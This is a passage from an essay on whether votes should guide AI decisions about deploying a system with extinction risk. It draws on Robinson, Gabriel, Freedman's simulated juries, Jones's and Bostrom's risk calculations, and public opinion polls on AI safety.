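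Robinson classifies the Moral Machine system as a compromise solution. She thinks compromise is popular among AI researchers partly because many people outside moral philosophy doubt that there are objective moral facts. She cautions that compromise may still be appropriate if such facts exist, since there could be good moral reasons for it. An epistemic solution does not require moral realism as defined here either, because by "moral fact" Robinson means only a moral truth. This excludes error theory but allows, for example, truths that depend on a culture's practices.

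Robinson doubts that crowds are wise about morality. The researcher Seth Baum had suggested that combining many people's views might give better results because each person contributes something the others lack. Robinson replies that finding the correct moral theory may be more like finding the correct theory of physics. A popular vote on physics would probably produce an inaccurate "folk physics", and a vote on morality might similarly produce a "folk morality".

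This is a serious objection to asking voters to choose a moral theory. It is weaker when they are judging a familiar case, because people may not need a theory to do that, just as they can catch a ball without understanding mechanics. But the example ballot asks voters to judge an unfamiliar case, so their intuitions about it may be as unreliable as their intuitions about particles moving close to the speed of light.

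### Whether doubt about moral facts favours compromise

People who disagree about option A may also disagree about whether there are any moral facts. Robinson considers an argument that this favours compromise.

1. When people disagree morally, a decision must not presuppose any moral claim that some of them contest.
2. Most real moral disagreements are partly about whether moral facts exist.
3. Epistemic solutions presuppose that they do, and compromise solutions don't.
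4. Most cases therefore call for a compromise solution.

If this argument were sound, a designer could support voting without taking a position on moral realism. But Robinson thinks it is hard to accept the first premise without also accepting that a decision must not presuppose any contested claim, moral or not. People disagree about how to settle disagreements as well as about what is right. If the claim that we should compromise is a moral claim, the first premise rules it out whenever somebody contests it. If it isn't a moral claim, the broader principle rules it out anyway, and no decision would be legitimate.

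For example, some of the 400 people who lost the vote might say that a majority has no right to make patients wait. A designer who answers that majority rule is fair presupposes a contested moral claim. Kelsen faced a similar difficulty when he tried to derive majority rule from relativism. The third premise therefore holds for compromise as a way of keeping the peace, but not for the claim that people ought to compromise.

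In her other reply, Robinson constructs an argument for the opposite conclusion, that metaethical disagreement favours epistemic solutions. If there is any chance that moral facts exist, perhaps we should assume that they do, because if they don't, our choice makes no moral difference. She finds this argument equally unpersuasive, because someone who doubts that there are moral facts may still think that there are facts about what is rational. A mistake would then matter even if it was not a moral one.

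She concludes that metaethical disagreement doesn't settle whether to treat votes as evidence or as material for a compromise. If we want to act morally, we lose nothing morally by assuming there are moral facts, but one of those facts could be that we ought to compromise. She allows that compromise may be the only approach that makes sense if there are no moral facts.

### Choosing the least risky starting point

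Robinson proposes choosing between the approaches by comparing their moral risk, meaning how likely a moral mistake is and how bad it would be. In her example, people disagree about a law requiring seatbelts. The AI Decider could be unsure whether the law is right but certain that it should compromise. The people affected might then disagree about whether it should compromise, and about how to handle that disagreement. The designers have to start somewhere, and Robinson thinks they should start where the moral risk is lowest.

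Whether a compromise or an epistemic method is better depends a lot on the information available. A compromise about healthcare that inferred people's preferences from their Amazon purchases could be riskier than an epistemic method that drew on the views of moral philosophers. With better information about people's preferences, the compromise could be less risky.

Comparing moral risks is sensible, but it will often bring back the original dispute. Voters who disagree about whether possible people count will also disagree about how risky it is to let people now alive decide. Robinson accepts that designers will have to make such choices without complete agreement or certainty. To keep her problem manageable, she also assumes that we know who a decision affects and that they all get equal weight, but voters on the example ballot disagree about both.

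### Fair principles without a true theory

Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) starts from a different question, "is there a fair way to decide what principles AI should align with?" Gabriel asks this because, as Robinson quotes him, he thinks reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, and he wants to prevent some of them from imposing their values on others. He considers several possibilities, including human rights (if people around the world already agree on them) and principles chosen behind the veil of ignorance.

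Gabriel can pursue this question without knowing which moral theory is true. He still has to claim that imposing values on people is unfair and that this unfairness matters, but both realists and expressivists can make that claim. Neither Robinson nor Gabriel starts from a particular moral theory, but Gabriel aims for fairness, while Robinson leaves open whether fairness or accuracy should come first.

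The role of a vote depends on which of Gabriel's possibilities a designer adopts. If principles are fair because people would choose them behind a veil of ignorance, a jury theorem could apply, so a vote could be evidence of which principles are fair. If principles are fair because everyone had an equal say in choosing them, the vote makes the choice fair but isn't evidence that the principles were already fair. Robinson classes the veil of ignorance as a moral solution because its result could ignore everything the people affected actually think. For example, people behind the veil might choose cars that minimise total harm, while most actual buyers prefer cars that protect their passengers. Robinson adds that the people affected could still disagree about what people behind the veil would choose and how much that matters.

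Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that no method of combining opinions can avoid such commitments. Designers who leave the moral question to a vote still have to decide who counts, how to measure people's views and which rule to use. On their account, voting moves the moral choices to the design of the vote, where they may be harder to notice.

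They show that the rule for combining considerations can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. Their example is a system that has to decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects a child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it online preserves the document and access to material in the public domain, but harms the child's dignity. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If any consideration against an option is enough to rule it out, the system can do neither.

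The organisers of the example ballot have many similar choices to make. If the vote is 600 to 400 for waiting, B wins by simple majority, but A wins if deployment is the default and a delay needs two-thirds of the vote. Baum and Slavkovik also think that some decisions should remain with individuals. Someone who objects to nudity could set their own phone to block it, whatever other users prefer. That solution isn't available here, because human extinction would affect everyone, whatever each person chose.

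Moving a moral disagreement from the decision to the voting procedure can still help, but only if people disagree less about the procedure. Two people who will never agree about euthanasia may readily agree that every adult should have one vote on it. On the example ballot, people may disagree at least as much about the procedure, because whether possible people count is central to both. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, and ask only that designers justify their choices and leave them open to challenge.

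This shows that a designer can't present the result of a vote as morally neutral simply because it came from a count. But it doesn't show that voting presupposes moral realism, since an expressivist or a constructivist can also defend a view about who should vote.

### Juries from three centuries

People's values also change, so a system that follows today's majority may not reflect the views of a later one. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to keep AI systems up to date without retraining them from scratch. A system produces several answers to a question, and a "jury" of small models, each trained to predict one person's preferences, votes on them. As values change, developers add models of new people to the jury.

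To test the idea, Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each juror gives a positive or negative weight to six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. About three-quarters of the sixteenth-century jurors are "traditionalists", who give authority and purity an average weight of 1.2 and equality −1. Among the twenty-first-century jurors, 70% are "progressives", who give care and equality 1.2, authority −0.4 and purity −0.6. An AI model wrote ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Each answer was rated from −2 to 2 on each concern. A juror's score for an answer is calculated by multiplying each rating by the juror's weight for that concern and adding the results.

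For each century, Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 people and applied four voting rules. On whether women should have the same rights as men, every sixteenth-century jury chose an answer that begins with the claim that heaven set man over woman. Twentieth-century juries usually chose to extend the vote to women who had earned it through war work, while twenty-first-century juries usually chose identical rights without conditions. Juries from the three centuries also favoured different answers about marriage.

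Juries drawn equally from all three centuries were less predictable. On women's rights, they most often chose the sixteenth-century answer under two rules that emphasize first choices, and the twentieth-century answer under two rules that draw more on the full rankings. Across the three questions, the most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases for single-century juries, but in only one of three for mixed juries. This supports Baum and Slavkovik's point about the choice of rule. With only two options, as on the example ballot, all four rules amount to simple majority voting, though someone still has to choose those options.

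A realist would say that the three centuries can't all be right about women's rights, unless their circumstances made different laws correct. Schamberger made a similar argument about parliaments that disagree. But his evidence came from real laws, whereas Freedman's juries disagree because Freedman gave them different values. The juries are more useful for showing how little can be concluded from a consistent result. All 200 sixteenth-century juries agreed on women's rights because nearly all their members had similar values. We could learn more about those values by drawing another 200 from the same population, but not whether the values were correct.

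On the witchcraft question, the twentieth-century juries most often agreed with the sixteenth-century ones that the authorities should punish witches. This result is historically implausible, and it probably arose because the simulated jurors have moral weights but no beliefs about whether witchcraft is real. Someone in 1950 could have cared deeply about authority and purity and still opposed witch trials because they did not believe in witches. Some apparent changes in moral values are changes in factual belief, and a model that records only values cannot distinguish the two.

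Freedman also proves a limit on how far a regularly updated jury can fall behind the population. If the jury covers ω periods and the population's values move by at most δ from one period to the next, the part of the error that comes from using jurors recruited in earlier periods is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With five periods and a δ of 0.1, the limit is 0.2. Recruiting from fewer periods keeps the jury more current but makes it smaller, so it may represent the population less accurately.

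This measure of error suits a conventionalist, because it compares the jury's values with the population's present values. A sixteenth-century jury that perfectly reproduced the values of its time would have had no error. Freedman says the method works in either direction through time, so it would follow a society towards intolerance as accurately as away from it. A realist would want to know whether the change was an improvement, which the measure can't show.

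Realists still have a reason to want a system that can change. If voters are wrong about a moral question today, a system that makes their answer permanent will keep repeating the mistake, while one that keeps consulting people might eventually correct it. That correction requires people to consult later, and mistakenly choosing option A on the example ballot might leave none.

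## Present benefits against extinction risk as a question for voters (2023 to 2026)

The example ballot uses invented figures, but economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify. These calculations combine forecasts with assumptions about what people want and whose lives count. A jury theorem can apply to the forecasts whether or not moral realism is true, so it matters how much of the answer depends on the assumptions.

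### Jones's calculation

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries an extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ · e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If it survives, N people enjoy that level of consumption forever, each receiving utility u(c) a year. Extinction has a utility of zero. With future utility discounted at a rate ρ, expected welfare is

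e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c).

Running the system slightly longer adds a chance δ of losing u(c). It also adds consumption of g · c, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c). The planner should stop when the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N and ρ multiply both the cost and the benefit, so they cancel.

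Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10. The planner should therefore run the system until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a parameter, γ. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If c is consumption relative to today's, utility is 6 + log c, and so is the value of a year of life. That value reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means people are about 55 times richer than today. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4),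 or 33%.

If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4.4%. The planner stops much sooner because utility is already 6 and can never rise above 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better.

These results match Jones's own, but they depend heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side falls to 5, below today's value of 6, so the planner should not run the system at all with either curvature. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". For simplicity, he also assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the 40 years measure how heavily the planner uses AI.

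### Facts, preferences and moral choices

Anyone voting on Jones's conclusion would need a view on each of these inputs.

| Input | Jones's assumption | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Fact |
| Extinction risk | 1% or 2% a year | Fact |
| Value of a year of life | Six years' consumption | Preference |
| Curvature of utility | 1, 2 or 3 | Preference, but a moral choice when one person's gain has to offset another's loss |
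| Whose value of life to use | The average American's | Moral choice |
| Discount rate | Cancels in the simple model | Preference about one's own future, moral choice about other people's |
| Weight of future people | Equal, apart from discounting | Moral choice |
| Goal | Greatest expected total utility | Moral choice |

People disagree widely even about the facts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth and collects estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. These include less than 0.01% in a scenario linked to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 10% by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, and roughly 10% to 25% from heads of AI companies such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The forecasting site Metaculus puts AI's contribution to extinction risk by 2100 at about three percentage points.

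The value of a year of life is a fact about preferences. Economists usually infer it from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, and voters can be right or wrong about it. But preferences differ, and Jones points out that poor people may be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should refuse to run the system. Someone with the same utility function but half the consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would do best to run it for 5.4 years, at a total risk of 10%. Extinction would kill both of them, so the planner has to decide whose preferences count, and measuring those preferences more accurately wouldn't settle that.

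Caring less about your own life in forty years than about your life now is a preference, but giving less weight to people who haven't been born is a moral choice. The discount rate cancels out in the simple model because growth and extinction affect all future years in the same proportion. In Jones's second model, the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI, so future generations would become rich anyway and have less to gain from the gamble.

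In that model, Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for immediate unlimited consumption. If γ is 2 and the discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1% a year, the planner should accept a 7% risk. Lowering the rate to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk to 3%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight.

If AI also halves the death rate, the effect reverses, and lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones explains this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives twice as long. The population then doubles, so a planner who adds up everyone's utility should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to bring this about.

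How much risk the planner should accept depends heavily on the assumption about births. If people had half as many children and the population stayed constant, total utility would not change, and by the same reasoning the planner should accept no risk for the sake of longer lives. Voters could agree on every medical forecast and still disagree about whether one life of 200 years is better than two of 100.

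### How one vote hides the reasons for it

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether to run Jones's system for 20 years, which would make survivors about seven times richer. Each voter compares the expected utility of running it with today's utility of 6.

| Number of voters | Yearly risk they expect | Total risk over 20 years | Curvature | Expected utility | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 18% | 1 | 6.55 | Yes |
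| 300 | 1% | 18% | 2 | 5.62 | No |
| 300 | 2% | 33% | 1 | 5.36 | No |

The system loses by 600 to 400. Of its opponents, 300 accept the same facts as its supporters but get less from extra wealth, and the other 300 value wealth as the supporters do but expect a higher risk. If new evidence convinced everyone that the yearly risk was 1%, the second group would change their votes, and the system would win by 700 to 300. If all 600 opponents had accepted the 1% figure from the start and had a curvature of 2, the same evidence would not change any votes.

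Someone who sees only the vote totals can't tell these electorates apart, so they don't know whether to commission more safety research or to argue about values. Organisers could ask people separately what risk they expect and what risk they would accept. A jury theorem could then apply to the answers about expected risk, in line with moral separability, but majority voting on acceptable risk would still need some other defence.

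On the example ballot, all the voters accept the figures, so any disagreement among them must come from preferences or moral choices. The moral choice with the largest effect is probably whether to count people who don't exist yet.

### People now alive and people who might live

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. He argues that going without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is also unsafe for them, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

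His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. They would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) · 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

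Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which that risk declines. The waiting time that maximises life expectancy is

(1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait about nine years when the risk starts at 50% and eight months when it starts at 20%. They should launch at once when it starts at 5%.

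On the example ballot, this reasoning favours option A. Deploying now gives each living person an expected 0.98 × 1,400 = 1,372 years, while waiting gives about 1,094, because 22% of people would die during the ten years at a death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate overstates near-term deaths, since much of the world's population is young. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 8% would die and waiting would give each person about 1,290 years, which is still fewer than under option A.

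Bostrom's more detailed models allow for discounting, a better quality of life after launch, and people who value the later years of a very long life less. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom does not treat this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

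Even if only living people count, someone has to decide how to weigh their interests. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best wait. Bostrom considers and rejects a view he calls "full cup", on which years of life beyond about 70 add little. On that view, the old have little to lose and the young might miss their full 70 years, so the best wait is significantly longer.

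In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, says he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His fear is for someone now alive, so one can oppose an early launch without rejecting Bostrom's premise about who counts.

Bostrom doesn't claim that this premise gives the whole answer. In an opening note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. He had argued from that perspective in his 2003 article, "Astronomical Waste", that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

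The two perspectives can differ sharply on the example ballot. With the lower death rate, each living person loses about 80 expected years of life by waiting, but humanity's chance of survival rises by 1.5 percentage points. If all years of life count equally, waiting is better when a surviving humanity would go on to live more than 80/0.015, or about 5,300, years for each person now alive. Four future people per living person, each living 1,400 years, would be enough. For anyone who expects humanity to last for thousands of generations, the risk of losing those generations will therefore far outweigh the years lost by waiting.

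### Whether one weighting is correct

Voters could also choose a weight between these extremes. Suppose there would be 1,000 future people, each living 1,400 years, for every person now alive. Waiting is then better if a year of a future person's life has more than about 0.4% of the weight of a year of a living person's life.

Perhaps no single weight for future people is correct, and all the weights within some range are equally defensible. If the range runs from 5% to 100%, option B is better at every weight in it, so B is correct even though the exact weight is indeterminate. If the range starts at zero, A is better at some weights and B at others, so the ballot may have no correct answer. Whether it has one also depends on the facts. If deploying now carried a 10% risk of extinction, waiting would be better even for people now alive, and B would be correct whatever weight future people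 had.

Like the choice behind the veil of ignorance, whether the range includes zero depends largely on whether never existing is a loss to anyone. Both answers have able defenders, but they may not be equally correct, since one side may be making a mistake that nobody has yet identified.

Realists can hold that one exact weight is correct, though nobody knows it, or that moral facts rule out some weights and leave the rest open, much as Rawls thought about the savings rate. If the open range includes weights on both sides of 0.4%, the ballot has no correct answer even for a realist.

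The vote wouldn't show whether the question has a correct answer. Voters might split evenly because neither option is correct or because the correct one is hard to recognise. A lopsided result would be no clearer, especially if it favoured A, because voters may be biased towards the present. Organisers could learn more about voters' values by repeating the ballot with different levels of risk. The level at which someone switches from A to B indicates roughly how much weight they give to the future, provided they aren't just protecting themselves.

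### What pollsters have asked

The questions in an Australian survey were similar to the example ballot. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% of 933 respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

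That is far more cautious than Bostrom's simplest calculation, in which people would accept a risk of up to 33% for another 20 years of life. Some respondents may value the years they already expect much more than extra ones, which is a personal preference. Others may think that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, which is a moral judgement. Asking what people would support or accept doesn't separate these reasons. A catastrophe may also fall short of extinction. The question about delay, as Noetel describes it, doesn't mention the benefits people would give up by waiting.

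In other polls, voters give forecasts. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Some voters who thought extinction was likely may have left AI out because they think no politician can do anything about it, not because they don't care.

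In October 2025, the Australian polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 adults by text message, and 25% said that AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. This is also a forecast, but a vague one, because anyone who accepts the example ballot's 2% figure should agree that there is a risk, even though they think extinction very unlikely.

If the question fixes the odds, voters don't have to forecast them. *Should we build ASI*, an undated web page, describes a hypothetical global vote on artificial superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. Voters who accepted these odds could disagree only about preferences and values, but a yes or no vote wouldn't show whether they were reporting what they wanted or what they thought was right.

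Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers more of the reasoning behind people's answers. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It first gave them a description of superhuman AI, which mentioned that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". Of those surveyed, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% considered potential human extinction a good reason not to. These judgements about reasons could be mistaken. Many people evidently accept reasons on both sides, but their answers don't indicate how much risk the benefits would justify.

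Respondents who knew more about current AI were more worried about extinction. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do, 79% considered extinction risk a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. High scorers were also older and better educated than the others, so their knowledge may not explain the difference. Even if it does, knowing what AI can do doesn't make someone a better judge of how much future people matter.

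The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. A question about what "should" happen comes closest to asking for a moral judgement, though people may still answer with what they would like. The option of waiting for proof also lets them avoid the tradeoff. Someone who would accept a 2% risk if necessary might still choose to wait for a safe system, because the question doesn't mention any downside to waiting.

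A more recent poll shows how much a majority can depend on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. They favored banning more powerful systems until research proved them safe by 63% to 17% when the only alternative was no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they chose the standards over the ban by 66% to 21%. Both questions measured policy preferences. If most voters on the example ballot would rather deploy the system under strict safeguards, a majority for waiting could be right that B is better than A and still not have chosen the best policy.

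In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is a judgement about what companies ought to do, but again no one had to choose a level of risk. Another question measured general attitudes, namely whether people were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. Among voters aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned, compared with 41% of those under 35. Older people have the most to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's model, so their concern is some evidence against assuming that they answer out of self-interest. But as Bostrom notes, they may consider AI riskier than younger people do, or be thinking of their grandchildren.

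### What public buy-in would establish

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public buy-in.

This requires moral judgments from scientists as well as the public, because scientists can't certify that a system is safe enough without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Two researchers who agree that a system has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction may have a moral disagreement about whether that counts as reliably safe.

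Public buy-in might be valuable as evidence that building superintelligence is right. If so, a jury theorem could apply, and voters would have to be competent at weighing the risk against the benefits. Buy-in might instead be valuable as consent, because it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk they have refused. This is also a moral claim, but it requires voters to be good judges only of what they are willing to accept.

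Scientific agreement about safety could produce much of the buy-in. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and roughly another 34% wanted proof of safety first. If those 34% were convinced, opposition might fall from 64% to 30%. But such a majority would be poor evidence that a 2% risk of extinction is worth taking, because many of its members would have agreed only once they believed the system was safe.
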